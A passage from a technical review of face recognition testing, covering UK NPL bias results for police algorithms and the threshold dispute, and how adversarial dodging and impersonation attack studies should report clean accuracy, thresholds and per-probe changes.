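| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

A paper could report any TPIR in this table as the clean accuracy of the same software on the same photos. The system misses the enrolled person in three searches when no threshold is set and in about 285 at a threshold of 0.90.

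Staff marked the eyes by hand in 28 probes whose first results looked odd, for instance because the software had not found the eyes or had matched a small face in the background. If all 28 had counted as misses, rank-1 accuracy would still have been about 99.1%.

None of the 3,914 searches produced a false positive at a threshold of 0.90, but this is weaker evidence than the number of searches suggests, because the photos show only 401 people. If the searches were independent, the upper 95% confidence limit on FPIR would be 0.08%. Based on the number of people instead, the limit is about 0.7%, so up to that share of strangers could have a lookalike in the gallery.

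### Differences between groups

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall FPIR was 2.7%, but it was 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Nearly all the false positives among Black volunteers came from women.

| Group | Volunteers | TPIR at 0.90 | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 96.9% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 45 | 99.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
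| Black women | 60 | 90.1% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 51 | 83.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 82 | 92.1% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 86 | 90.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

(The TPIRs count a search as correct if the right person is among the top two candidates. The other 24 volunteers had mixed or other backgrounds.)

Misses and false positives affected different groups. Black men had the lowest TPIR at a threshold of 0.90 but very few false positives at 0.80. Asian volunteers had the highest TPIR and many false positives. FPIR was 5.2% for volunteers in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

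The group figures are imprecise because each group is small. The standard error for Black women is 2.6 percentage points, so their true FPIR at a threshold of 0.80 could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. For White volunteers, the standard error equals the rate, which implies that all their false positives came from one person. The difference between Black and White women is therefore well established, but its size is uncertain and depends on the threshold. FPIR was almost 100 times higher for Black women than for White women at 0.80, 12 times higher at 0.75 and five times higher at 0.70.

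Because the groups differ so much, the overall FPIR depends on whom the police search for. NPL recalculated the share of non-mated searches that return anyone for three mixes of probes, using the same software, gallery and threshold of 0.70. The share was 34% with equal numbers of probes from the six groups, 15% with the ethnic mix of England and Wales, and 13% with the ethnic mix of people arrested.

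When police search a database with a crime-scene photo, a false match mainly harms the enrolled person it returns, who may become a suspect. When each group supplied the same number of probes, Black women made up 20% of the top candidates in non-mated searches with no threshold and 37% at a threshold of 0.70. But the threshold left two thirds of the candidate lists empty, so the number of Black women ranked first fell from 20 to about 13 per 100 searches.

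### IDEMIA on the same photos

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has chosen an IDEMIA algorithm for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (October 2025) repeats the test with the same 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches. The algorithm ranked the right person first in every mated search.

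Its scores are on a different scale from Cognitec's. The right person always scored at least 3981, and after NPL excluded the twins, no stranger scored above 3051. Any threshold between these values, such as 3500, therefore gives a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0%, with no difference between groups.

Without a threshold, the two algorithms' rank-1 results differ by only three searches out of 3,513. When the threshold is high enough to exclude every false positive, Cognitec misses 8.1% of mated probes and IDEMIA misses none. Both were tested on the same photos, so this difference comes from the algorithms, not the people or cameras.

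Rank-1 accuracy can hide group differences too. In the 2023 NEC study, every search of a still photo without a threshold also returned the right person at rank 1. In *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, the police concluded that NEC's performance in these searches did not vary between demographic groups. By the same measure, Cognitec's performance would also have appeared to vary little between groups.

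IDEMIA's perfect result applies only to a range of thresholds that NPL found using the test photos themselves. Outside that range, error rates differed between groups. At a threshold of 2010, FPIR was 5.0% overall, 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, although only the difference by age was statistically significant. At 7727, TPIR was 95.0% overall, 90.2% for Black women and 95.3% for Black men. With Cognitec at 0.90, Black men had a lower TPIR than Black women, so the direction of a group difference can depend on the algorithm.

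The twins would also have made the result less than perfect. However, IDEMIA could use a stricter threshold. At 6040, almost twice the highest score of any stranger other than the twins, it still identified 99.0% of mated probes.

### Volunteers walking past live cameras

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. To test it, the volunteers walked past the cameras about ten times each, among the crowds at five real police deployments in London and Cardiff. They were not on the watchlist the police used that day, but NPL later replayed the video against a test watchlist that included them.

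The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (March 2026) reports results for 3,988 walks. NPL ran the video once with the volunteers on a watchlist of 180,000 photos, to measure the true-positive identification rate (TPIR), and once without them, to measure the false-positive identification rate (FPIR).

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | False alerts |
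|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 48 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 21 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 7 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 2 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0 |

These TPIRs cover the whole system, because a walk counts as a miss even if the software never detected the volunteer's face. Even at a very low threshold of 40, the system missed 4.6% of walks. TPIR also varied by location. At a threshold of 55, it ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. More Black volunteers took part at Piccadilly Circus than elsewhere, so part of any difference in TPIR between groups may come from the location.

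Only three volunteers caused the seven false alerts at a threshold of 55. The group averages imply that one Black woman caused five of them, because she was falsely matched to someone on the watchlist in half of her walks. Seven alerts from three people are too few to estimate differences between groups, so NPL's finding of no statistically significant differences at this threshold is weak evidence that none exist.

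Real watchlists are much smaller than 180,000 photos. NPL assumed that FPIR is proportional to watchlist size and that TPIR stays the same as the size changes, which is reasonable when FPIR is low. The table compares the main results.

| Algorithm | Probes | Gallery images | Threshold | TPIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | Photos | 180,000 | 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |
| IDEMIA | Photos | 180,000 | 3500 | 100% | 0.0% |
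| Corsight | Live video | 180,000 | 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% |
| Corsight | Live video | 18,000 | 55 | 89% (assumed) | 0.017% (scaled) |
| Corsight | Live video | 1,800 | 55 | 89% (assumed) | 0.002% (scaled) |
| NEC (2023) | Live video | 10,000 | 0.6 | 89% | 0.017% |

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, recommends an FPIR below one in 1,000 in most live deployments. With a watchlist of 18,000 people and a threshold of 50, Corsight meets this target on average, at one in 1,900. For Black women, however, the estimate is about one in 375, so NPL judged this setting not equitable.

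British police forces set their own thresholds for live face recognition. According to PoliticsHome, police in Essex and Suffolk use 0.55, and Suffolk's policy allows an officer to approve a lower setting, for example right after a terrorist attack. In the Corsight test, lowering the threshold from 55 to 50 raised TPIR by 2.4 percentage points and tripled the false alerts. Essex later paused its live deployments because of possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

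### Applying the results to police searches

Police records of live deployments don't show whom the system missed, so they cannot replace tests with enrolled volunteers. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 Metropolitan Police alerts (99.5%) at a threshold of 0.6 were correct. Nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without triggering an alert. In NPL's tests, the software may be just as reliable when it raises an alert and still miss an enrolled volunteer on one walk in ten.

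The volunteers were more cooperative than many people on a real watchlist would be. NPL asked them to walk through the camera's field of view and not to look down at their phones. Every day of filming was sunny. The enrolled photos for the Corsight test were taken on the day of the walks, so the test did not measure the effect of ageing, which was large in NIST's results.

The still photos were much better than many that police search with. The eyes were about 200 pixels apart, compared with five or six in the shrunken mugshots on which a fixed threshold failed. If a smartphone photo was blurred or the volunteer's eyes were closed, the photographer took another. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test, police probes typically come from security cameras, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media. Cognitec's TPIR of 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 is therefore weak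 evidence of its accuracy on a frame from a doorbell camera.

The real gallery, the Police National Database, also contains about 19 million searchable custody photos, roughly 100 times as many as the test gallery. If its mix of people were the same, FPIR could be up to 100 times higher at the same threshold, so the 0.2% measured at a threshold of 0.85 could rise to as much as 20%.

But the database probably has a very different demographic mix from NPL's balanced test gallery. If it resembles recent arrest figures, about 69% of its photos show White men and 1% show Black women. It would hold over 400 times as many photos of White men as the test gallery, but only about six times as many of Black women. Since most false matches occur within a group, FPIR would probably rise much more for White men. The gap between groups could be considerably smaller in real searches than in NPL's test, though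 nobody has published a test on the full database.

### The dispute over the police threshold

NPL's first findings about Cognitec reached the Home Office in March 2024, according to *Police*, a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) describes internal police documents that revealed what happened next. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and their national council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced it. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision a month later.

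This fall does not show how many useful leads the police lost, because a possible match may be the wrong person. On NPL's clear photos, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lowered TPIR by only eight percentage points and removed all the false positives, which had occurred in a third of non-mated searches. If police probes were equally clear, many of the lost leads would have been false. But the right person's score is lower in poor images, so the higher threshold may also have removed many correct matches. The published figures do not separate the false leads from the correct ones.

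DESIblitz, a news site, quotes the police lead for the database as saying that the decision to return to the old threshold was not "taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The police also reissued training and guidance, and rely on a trained operator and an investigating officer to check every match. After the earlier NEC study, the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) criticised the idea of using settings to limit bias.

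The Home Office published the Cognitec and IDEMIA results on December 4, 2025. It said that at the setting the police use, Cognitec returns the right person in over 99% of searches for enrolled people, but is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It gave no FPIR for that setting and, according to Wilding and Boffey, refused to disclose the threshold. In NPL's test, a TPIR above 99% required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where FPIR was at least 2.7% overall and at least 9.9% for Black women.

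The ICO had learned of the bias only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. She asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity". Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that in August 2026, after auditing several forces, the ICO urged police to check accuracy and reduce bias.

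The replacement algorithm is free of statistically significant bias only at some thresholds. A Home Office spokesperson omitted this condition when telling Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the IDEMIA test more carefully states that there are settings with high accuracy and no significant differences between groups. The Home Office plans to choose the operating threshold using NPL's results and other evidence, but policing bodies could change it later.

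The government also asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. In November 2026, the Home Office announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*.

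## Why attack results need a high clean accuracy

A dodging attack succeeds when the system fails to identify an enrolled person, but systems also miss enrolled people in unaltered images. In NPL's live-camera test, Corsight's software missed about 11% of walks at a threshold of 55, although the volunteers were not trying to hide. If they had all worn adversarial glasses that did nothing, counting every miss as a success would have given the glasses a success rate of about 11%.

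To measure an attack's effect, a researcher has to separate it from the misses that would have happened without the attack. When clean accuracy is low, overall accuracy figures often leave the size of the effect very uncertain.

### What accuracy before and after an attack can show

Let $p$ be the TPIR on clean mated probes and $r$ the TPIR on the same probes after the attack, with the same gallery, threshold and list length. The harm done by the attack is $b$, the share of probes that go from right to wrong. A few probes may also go from wrong to right. If their share is $c$, then $r=p-b+c$, and so

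$$b=p-r+c.$$

A study that publishes only $p$ and $r$ leaves $c$ unknown. But $c$ cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed $r$ or $1-p$, the share of probes that were wrong to begin with. This gives

$$\max(0,\,p-r)\;\le\;b\;\le\;\min(p,\,1-r).$$

The width of this interval is the smallest of $p$, $1-p$, $r$ and $1-r$, so it is never more than $1-p$.

In an invented example, model A has a clean accuracy of $p=0.99$ and an accuracy under attack of $r=0.60$, so the attack turned between 39% and 40% of all probes from right to wrong. Model B has $p=0.80$ and $r=0.58$, which gives between 22% and 42%. A study that reported $1-r$ as the attack success rate would give 40% for A and 42% for B, so the two models would look similarly vulnerable.

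For every 100 probes, model B's results could have come about in either of these ways, or anything in between:

| Before the attack | After the attack | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 38 |
| Right | Wrong | 22 | 42 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |

The least harmful case is more plausible for a dodging attack, because the attack is designed to lower the right person's score and should seldom lead the system to identify a probe it had missed. The drop $p-r$ is therefore usually a better estimate of the harm than $1-r$. The drop is 39 points for model A and 22 for model B.

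The interval can be wide for real systems too. *ReFace* (Hussain, Huster and colleagues, 2022) reduced the accuracy of Amazon's face search from 82% to 16.4%, so the attack could have changed the result from right to wrong for anywhere between 65.6% and 82% of probes.

Some definitions of accuracy under attack remove the uncertainty by excluding images that the model gets wrong when clean but right under attack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) counts an image towards robust accuracy only if the model also classified the clean version correctly. With that definition, $c$ is zero and the harm is exactly $p-r$, so readers need to know which definition a study uses.

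$1-r$ can overstate an attack's success even when the interval is narrow. *CamPro* (2024) tested a privacy method that works inside the camera, and average identification accuracy on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, fell from 84.3% to 0.3%. The method must have turned about 84% of probes from right to wrong, since hardly any were right afterwards. $1-r$ would be 99.7%, but nearly 16 points of that were errors the systems already made on unaltered photos.

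*OPOM* (2022), a study of privacy masks that people could add to their photos, uses 100% minus top-1 accuracy as its success rate. But it also requires that the models recognise the test faces without a mask, so the rate starts near zero. Masks are only useful to people whom the system can recognise. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates on one of the datasets used in *OPOM*. *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2023) shows the starting point in another way, by listing the "success rate" of unaltered photos beside that of each attack.

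### Clean false positives and impersonation

In impersonation attacks, false positives that would occur without the attack can be mistaken for successes. Suppose the attackers are not enrolled and want the system to identify them as someone who is. If $q$ is the share of their clean probes that return a match and $s$ is the share after the attack, the attack created new matches for between $\max(0,\,s-q)$ and $\min(s,\,1-q)$ of the probes. This interval is never wider than $q$. With $q=10\%$ and $s=30\%$, the attack created new matches for 20% to 30% of probes. With $q=0.1\%$ and the same $s$, the range is 29.9% to 30%. A precise estimate therefore depends on a low FPIR, and a high TPIR does not help.

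*Ulixes* (2020), a verification study of altered photos, reports both kinds of error on the original photos. Before the alteration, the model accepted 91% of same-person pairs and 6% of different-person pairs. Afterwards it accepted about 40% and 8–11%. Without the clean figures, a reader might attribute all the false matches to the alteration, although the model already made more than half as many on the original photos.

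It is much harder for an attacker to be identified as one chosen person than as anyone enrolled. The international vocabulary for testing such attacks, as reproduced on nlfnorm.cz, allows either to count as success in an identification system, depending on the intended use. Without an attack, a system with a gallery of 1,000 people and an FPIR of 1% matches a stranger's clean photo to some enrolled person once in 100 searches. If the system returns at most one candidate, it returns any particular person once in 100,000 searches on average. A success rate of 2% would therefore be strong evidence that an attack works if the target was one chosen person, but weak evidence if a match to anyone enrolled counted.

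That average does not apply if the attacker chooses a lookalike. An identical twin might match without any attack, so a study should count how often searches with clean photos of the same attackers already match their chosen targets. If the attackers are enrolled, the comparison figure is instead the share of their clean searches that return the wrong person.

According to nlfnorm.cz, dodging can mean either that the attacker's own identity is missing from the results or that the system returns nobody. Someone on a watchlist may need the system to return nobody, since even a wrong name could prompt an operator to look more closely. A clean search that returns the wrong person counts as a miss in the first sense but not in the second.

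An attack that succeeds at impersonation can still fail at dodging. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) found that most images that worked as impersonations failed as dodges when the attacker had no access to the model being attacked. An altered photo can match both the target and the attacker, so a longer candidate list might contain both names.

Research on open-set object recognition makes a similar distinction. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2025), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, study "false novelty" attacks, which make a known category look unknown, and "false familiarity" attacks, which make an unknown category look known. In face search, false novelty corresponds to dodging where the search returns an empty list, and false familiarity corresponds to a stranger being taken for any enrolled person.

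### A system that no attack can change

A system that returns an empty list for every probe never identifies anyone, yet no alteration to an image can change its answer. Its FPIR is 0%, and every impersonation attempt fails.

Some measures of robustness would rank a system that always returns "nobody" first. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that papers differ on whether the model must classify the original image correctly for an attack to count as successful. Some papers count an attack as successful whenever the answer changes, so no attack on this system can succeed because its answer never changes.

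*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) defines the robustness radius as the distance from an image to the nearest input that gets a different label. Only a classifier that gives every input the same label can keep this radius above a fixed minimum everywhere, since any other classifier has images close to the boundary between two labels. The paper therefore proposes astuteness, the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly and that have at least a given radius. Astuteness can never exceed clean accuracy, so a system that identifies nobody scores zero on mated probes.

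Real systems can have a milder form of the same problem when they reject many genuine users. *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks* (2023) discusses this for morphs, which blend two faces so that one photo can match both people. A system may accept few morphs only because it accepts few people. The study therefore reports the relative morph match rate, which adds the false non-match rate to the share of morphs accepted. A system that rejects everybody scores 100%, as does one that accepts every morph and every genuine user.

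The 2023 edition of the standard for testing attacks at the camera includes a similar sum, RIAPAR, which adds the rate of accepted attacks to the rate of rejected genuine users (Biometric Update, *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*). Such sums expose a system that stops attacks only because it rejects nearly everyone, but they give equal weight to errors with different consequences. Accepting 1% of attacks and rejecting 30% of users gives the same total as accepting 30% of attacks and rejecting 1% of users, so a study should also publish the two rates separately.

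### Comparing models at the same FPIR

A strict threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. Suppose one attack lowers an enrolled person's score against their own gallery photo from 0.70 to 0.45, and another raises a stranger's score against a gallery photo from 0.10 to 0.45. With the same model and images, only the impersonation succeeds at a threshold of 0.40, and only the dodge succeeds at 0.50.

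In *Breaking High Confidence* (2026), a baseline impersonation attack on Amazon's face comparison service succeeded at most 0.60% of the time at a confidence threshold of 99, but considerably more often at moderate thresholds. A stronger attack in the same study succeeded more than 92% of the time even at a high-security threshold. *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (2020) found that accepting slightly more false rejections could prevent nearly all the morphing attacks it tested.

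A strict threshold raises the apparent success rate of dodging attacks. In the *IDFace* tests, ArcFace missed 4.6% of mated probes at an FPIR of 1% and 35.3% at 0.01%. A dodging attack with no effect would therefore have a "success rate" of 35.3% at the stricter setting. To compare two models, a researcher should set each threshold to give the same FPIR on clean non-mated probes with the same gallery, then keep it fixed for the attack.

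Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (November 2026) showed in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* that many studies of facial privacy use thresholds that do not fit their own tests. Ten of the thirteen methods they surveyed used the same four thresholds, which first appeared in 2021, one for each of four common models. These thresholds are meant to give an FMR of 1%. They roughly do so on aligned faces, but most of the studies shrink the whole photo or crop it loosely without aligning the face. Pairs of whole photos of different people get higher similarity scores, probably because they share backgrounds and framing, and the old thresholds accepted 2.3–5.4% of them.

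A threshold that is too low makes dodging attacks look weaker and impersonation attacks look stronger. When Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın reran two published impersonation methods with the same attacked images but corrected thresholds, success rates fell from 30.2% to 14.1% for one and from 31.6% to 14.7% for the other.

Even the corrected thresholds are for verification, so the results cannot show how well an attack would work against an open-set search with a low FPIR.

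### Results for each probe

If a study publishes the result of every probe before and after the attack, readers can count the changes from right to wrong, so they know $b$ even when $p$ is low. This is a good reply to the argument from the bounds. For model B, readers could find the exact share of probes that the attack affected, which is anywhere from 22% to 42%.

Paired results also allow better statistical tests. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın use the exact McNemar test, which uses only the images whose result differs between two conditions. For a dodging attack, the test would compare the number of probes that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. If the attack had no systematic effect, the two numbers should be about equal.

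Pairing works less well for physical attacks, because the camera takes a new photo when someone puts on adversarial glasses, and that photo might have failed even without them. If clean TPIR is 90% and failures are independent between photos, 9% of people would be identified correctly in one clean photo and not in the next. At a clean TPIR of 99%, the figure is about 1%. The true figures would be lower, since failures tend to affect the same people repeatedly. A study of physical attacks should still take a second set of clean photos, preferably with ordinary glasses of the same shape.

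*Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) sensibly measures false non-match rates with and without interference at the same fixed false match rates. But it counts the attack as successful against a person whenever that person's false non-match rate is higher with interference, however small the increase. Even if the interference had no effect, chance could raise the rate for up to about half of the people.

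### Counting only the probes that were right before the attack

A common solution is to leave out the probes that the model got wrong when they were clean. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) calculates attack success this way, so that ordinary errors do not count as the attacker's work. Its accuracy after the attack is then

$$r=p\,(1-\text{attack success rate}),$$

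which depends on clean accuracy as well as robustness. *RobustBlack* (2024) also prefers the success rate for this reason, and points out that it equals $1-r$ only when clean accuracy is 100%.

Filtering out the probes that a model gets wrong without an attack gives a fair result for that model, but it can distort comparisons because each model is then tested on different probes. A model with low clean accuracy is tested only on its easiest probes, which are probably also the hardest to attack.

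Suppose a test has 80 easy probes and 20 hard ones. Model A correctly identifies all the easy probes and 19 of the hard ones, while model B identifies only the easy ones. An attack defeats both models on 20 of the easy probes and defeats A on 16 of the hard ones. Its success rate is 36 out of 99 (36%) against A and 20 out of 80 (25%) against B. Model B looks more robust, although the two models did equally well on the probes that both had identified, and A still identified three hard probes that B got wrong even without the attack.

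The comparison should therefore also cover the probes that every model got right when they were clean. If two models have clean accuracies of 99% and 80%, both get at least 79% of the probes right. With three models at 84%, that minimum falls to 52%. These shared probes are still easier than the full set, so the results may not apply to the rest. When every model has a high clean accuracy, hardly any probes are excluded, which mostly removes this problem.

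*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) examines how attacks on classifiers progress step by step. Its models had clean accuracies between 84% and 92%, and the analysis used 3,000 correctly classified samples per model. Using only correctly classified samples makes sense there, since an attack's path away from the right answer means little if the model never gave that answer. But differences between the models could partly reflect which samples each one got right.

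A low clean accuracy $p$ matters less when a study compares several attacks on one model, since every attack starts from the same clean errors. If no probe goes from wrong to right under attack, the difference in $1-r$ between two attacks equals the difference in harm. Each success rate would still be too high, because it includes the clean errors.

### High accuracy on an easy test

A researcher can raise the clean accuracy $p$ by making the test easier. *CamPro* reports an average identification accuracy on unaltered photos of 97.3% on LFW but 84.3% on CelebA. A small gallery, sharp photos or a lax threshold would also raise $p$. The bounds would then be narrow, but they would describe an attack on an easy task.

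Many dodging studies compare the altered photo with the unaltered version of the same photo. Without an attack, the two are identical and their similarity is 1, so clean accuracy is 100% for any model. A real gallery usually holds a different photo of the person, perhaps from years earlier, and the similarity between the two photos may be close to the threshold even before an attack. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also tested attacks against other photos of 142 people, with one to nine photos per person.

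High clean accuracy also does not measure how far the scores are from the threshold. Suppose two models both identify every clean probe at a threshold of 0.50, but the correct subject always scores 0.52 with one model and 0.80 with the other. An attack that lowers every score by 0.05 would reduce the first model's TPIR to zero and leave the second's at 100%.

A high $r$ may also mean only that the attack was weak, and a stronger one could lower it. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that the attack's success rate never falls when the attacker may change the image more, that it reaches 100% when there is no limit on the changes, and that doubling the number of optimisation steps does not increase it. They also recommend adapting attacks to the particular defence.

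Some conclusions therefore require high clean accuracy, though it is never enough on its own to establish them. It is needed to treat $1-r$ as the attack's effect. It is also needed to get a precise estimate from $p$ and $r$ alone when the model gets many probes right and many wrong under attack. In a study of digital attacks, results for each probe can take the place of high clean accuracy.

### What a study should report

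General guidance supports reporting clean accuracy but does not set a minimum. Carlini and colleagues list it among the items whose omission can invalidate a claim of robustness, mainly because a defence that ruins accuracy on ordinary images may be useless. For models that can reject an input, they suggest plotting clean accuracy against the rejection threshold. An open-set face search rejects an input when it returns an empty list, so the equivalent curve plots TPIR against FPIR. They warn that their checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a sound evaluation.

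The formal biometric standards treat ordinary errors and deliberate attacks separately. *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* (iTeh Standards) covers ordinary error rates, including those for identification, but not deliberate attacks. The attack-testing standard from ISO/IEC (2023) covers only attacks at the capture device, such as wearing a mask in front of a camera, and not changes to the pixels of an image file.

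How high $p$ needs to be depends on the difference a study wants to detect. If only overall rates are available, a clean TPIR of 99% leaves at most one percentage point of doubt about the attack's effect, and 90% leaves up to ten. An attack study on open-set identification should report:

- **The clean test:** TPIR and FPIR on unaltered probes, with the gallery size, the number of photos per person, the list length, and the numbers of people and probes.
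- **The threshold:** its value and how the researchers set it, using clean non-mated probes and the same image processing as in the attack. Every model in a comparison should have the same FPIR.
- **Changes in each direction:** how many probes went from right to wrong, went from wrong to right, stayed right and stayed wrong.
- **The denominator:** whether the success rate covers all probes or only those that were right before the attack. Comparisons between models should include a rate for the probes that all of them got right.
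- **The attacker's goal:** separate results for dodging and impersonation, each beside the rate at which clean photos meet the same goal. Impersonation of a chosen person needs its own figure.
- **Failed detections:** how many clean and attacked images contain no detectable face, and how the study counts them. Parlayıcı and colleagues count such an image as a successful dodge.
- **Similarity scores before and after the attack:** these remain informative when success rates are close to 0% or 100%. When Parlayıcı and colleagues varied the strength of an attack, the gap in success between two ways of preparing the photos varied 8.2-fold, while the gap in similarity varied only 1.34-fold.

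## Attack experiments and the clean accuracy behind them

Seven attack studies from 2020 to 2026 each measured clean performance differently. None reports TPIR and FPIR at one fixed threshold both before and after the attack. Four of the studies date from 2020 to 2022, so their figures describe older networks and older versions of commercial services. The three newer studies have several of the same gaps.

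### Pairs of photos instead of a search

Tong and colleagues tested five public models in 2021: VGGFace, FaceNet and three ArcFace models of different depths. The tests they call open-set used 100 people from LFW, with one frontal photo of each as the probe and another photo as the gallery image. The system accepted a person's two photos as a match if their cosine similarity was above a threshold meant to give an FMR of 0.1%. The attack success rate was one minus accuracy, so every pair that scored below the threshold counted as a successful dodge.

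This test verified pairs of images rather than searching a gallery, so no other person could outrank the right one, and no probe showed someone who wasn't enrolled. It is open-set only in the sense that the people in the test should be absent from the training data. Even that is doubtful for the ArcFace models, which were trained on MS-Celeb-1M, because a cleaned version of that dataset contains nearly half of LFW's identities.

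The success rate covers all 100 pairs, including any that the model would have missed without the attack. Neither the text nor the tables, including those in the appendix, give a clean accuracy for any model. The introduction mentions accuracies above 99%, but other researchers measured those on benchmarks, with different photos and thresholds.

The weakest attacks allow a rough estimate of the missing clean accuracy figures. An attack designed to cause misses should rarely correct a miss the model would have made anyway, so a model's clean miss rate is probably no higher than the lowest attack success rate on the same photos. For FaceNet, the lowest rate is 2%, from an attack that applies one noise pattern to several photos, so its clean accuracy was probably at least 98%.

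For VGGFace, the lowest attack success rate in the tables is 26%, so its clean accuracy could have been between 74% and 100%. The tables narrow the range even less for the ArcFace models, because nearly every attack on them succeeded more than 40% of the time. The one exception, a rate of 0%, looks like a misprint, since the same attack succeeded every time in a slightly easier setting. But according to the appendix, most sticker and eyeglass attacks prepared on a different model succeeded only about 20% of the time, so most clean miss rates were probably no higher than that.

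### Are open-set systems more vulnerable?

Tong and colleagues also turned each model into a closed-set classifier, which always picks one of the people it was trained on. They used 100 people from VGGFace2, another public dataset, with 150 training photos and one test photo per person. At least one weak attack on each classifier succeeded 0% of the time, or 2% for the VGGFace model, so the classifiers probably got nearly all of the clean test photos right.

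The finding that open-set systems are more vulnerable comes mainly from dodging attacks in which the attacker knew neither the training data nor the architecture, and so prepared the altered photos on other models. The success rates were as follows.

| Attack | VGGFace, closed-set | VGGFace, open-set | FaceNet, closed-set | FaceNet, open-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise over the whole photo | 40% | 26% | 83% | 55% |
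| Stickers on cheeks and forehead | 5% | 56% | 1% | 13% |
| Eyeglass frame | 23% | 79% | 13% | 54% |
| Face mask with coloured grid | 26% | 67% | 30% | 62% |

The open-set rate is higher in six of the eight comparisons. Faint noise is the exception, with a lower open-set rate for both models.

Ordinary errors cannot explain all of the difference between the open-set and closed-set tests. Even if VGGFace missed 26% of the clean pairs, the stickers would account for at least 30 of the 56 percentage points in the open-set test, compared with at most 5 in the closed-set test. The gap is larger when 20 photos share one sticker pattern. That attack never succeeded against the deepest ArcFace model as a classifier but succeeded against 97% of the open-set pairs.

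The cause of the difference is much less certain, because the two tests differ in more than whether the model has seen the person before:

- A dodge against the classifier succeeds only if one of the other 99 people outscores the right one. In the open-set test, the right person's score only has to fall below a threshold. NIST's results show how much a threshold can raise the miss rate even without an attack.
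- The classifier learned each person from 150 photos. The open-set system had one gallery photo per person.
- The test photos came from different datasets, and the attackers prepared their alterations on different substitute models.

A fairer test would use one model, one gallery photo per person and one threshold, and compare people in the training data with people outside it. The result shows that some attacks defeated pairwise matching at a strict threshold more easily than they defeated a 100-way classifier, but not that people outside the training data are easier to disguise.

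The results are also imprecise. With 100 photos, a success rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so many of the smaller differences between models could be due to chance.

The missing clean figures matter less for the impersonation tests, in which Tong and colleagues used 100 pairs of photos of different people. At an FMR of 0.1%, the expected number of false matches among 100 clean pairs is 0.1, so nearly every match after an attack would be due to the attack. That holds only if the threshold gives that FMR on these photos, and Tong and colleagues do not say which photos they used to set it.

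The clean figures matter more for the defence that the study tested, which retrains the classifiers on photos with adversarial rectangles. After retraining, face masks defeated FaceNet in 24% of cases, down from 100%. Retraining can make a model worse on ordinary photos, so some of that 24% may be new errors that would occur even without the mask.

### Clean rank-1 accuracy in small galleries

Hussain and colleagues measured clean identification in *ReFace*. They drew 1,000 random galleries from the VGGFace2 test set, each with one photo of 100 people, and searched each gallery with a second photo of each person in it. This makes 100,000 searches, although the same people appear in many galleries. They applied no threshold and reported rank-1 accuracy.

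With only 100 people enrolled, the best model, a ResNet trained with the SphereFace loss, ranked the right person first in 84.4% of clean searches. In verification, the same model correctly judged 95.2% of clean photo pairs. The verification figure alone would not have shown how often the model failed at identification.

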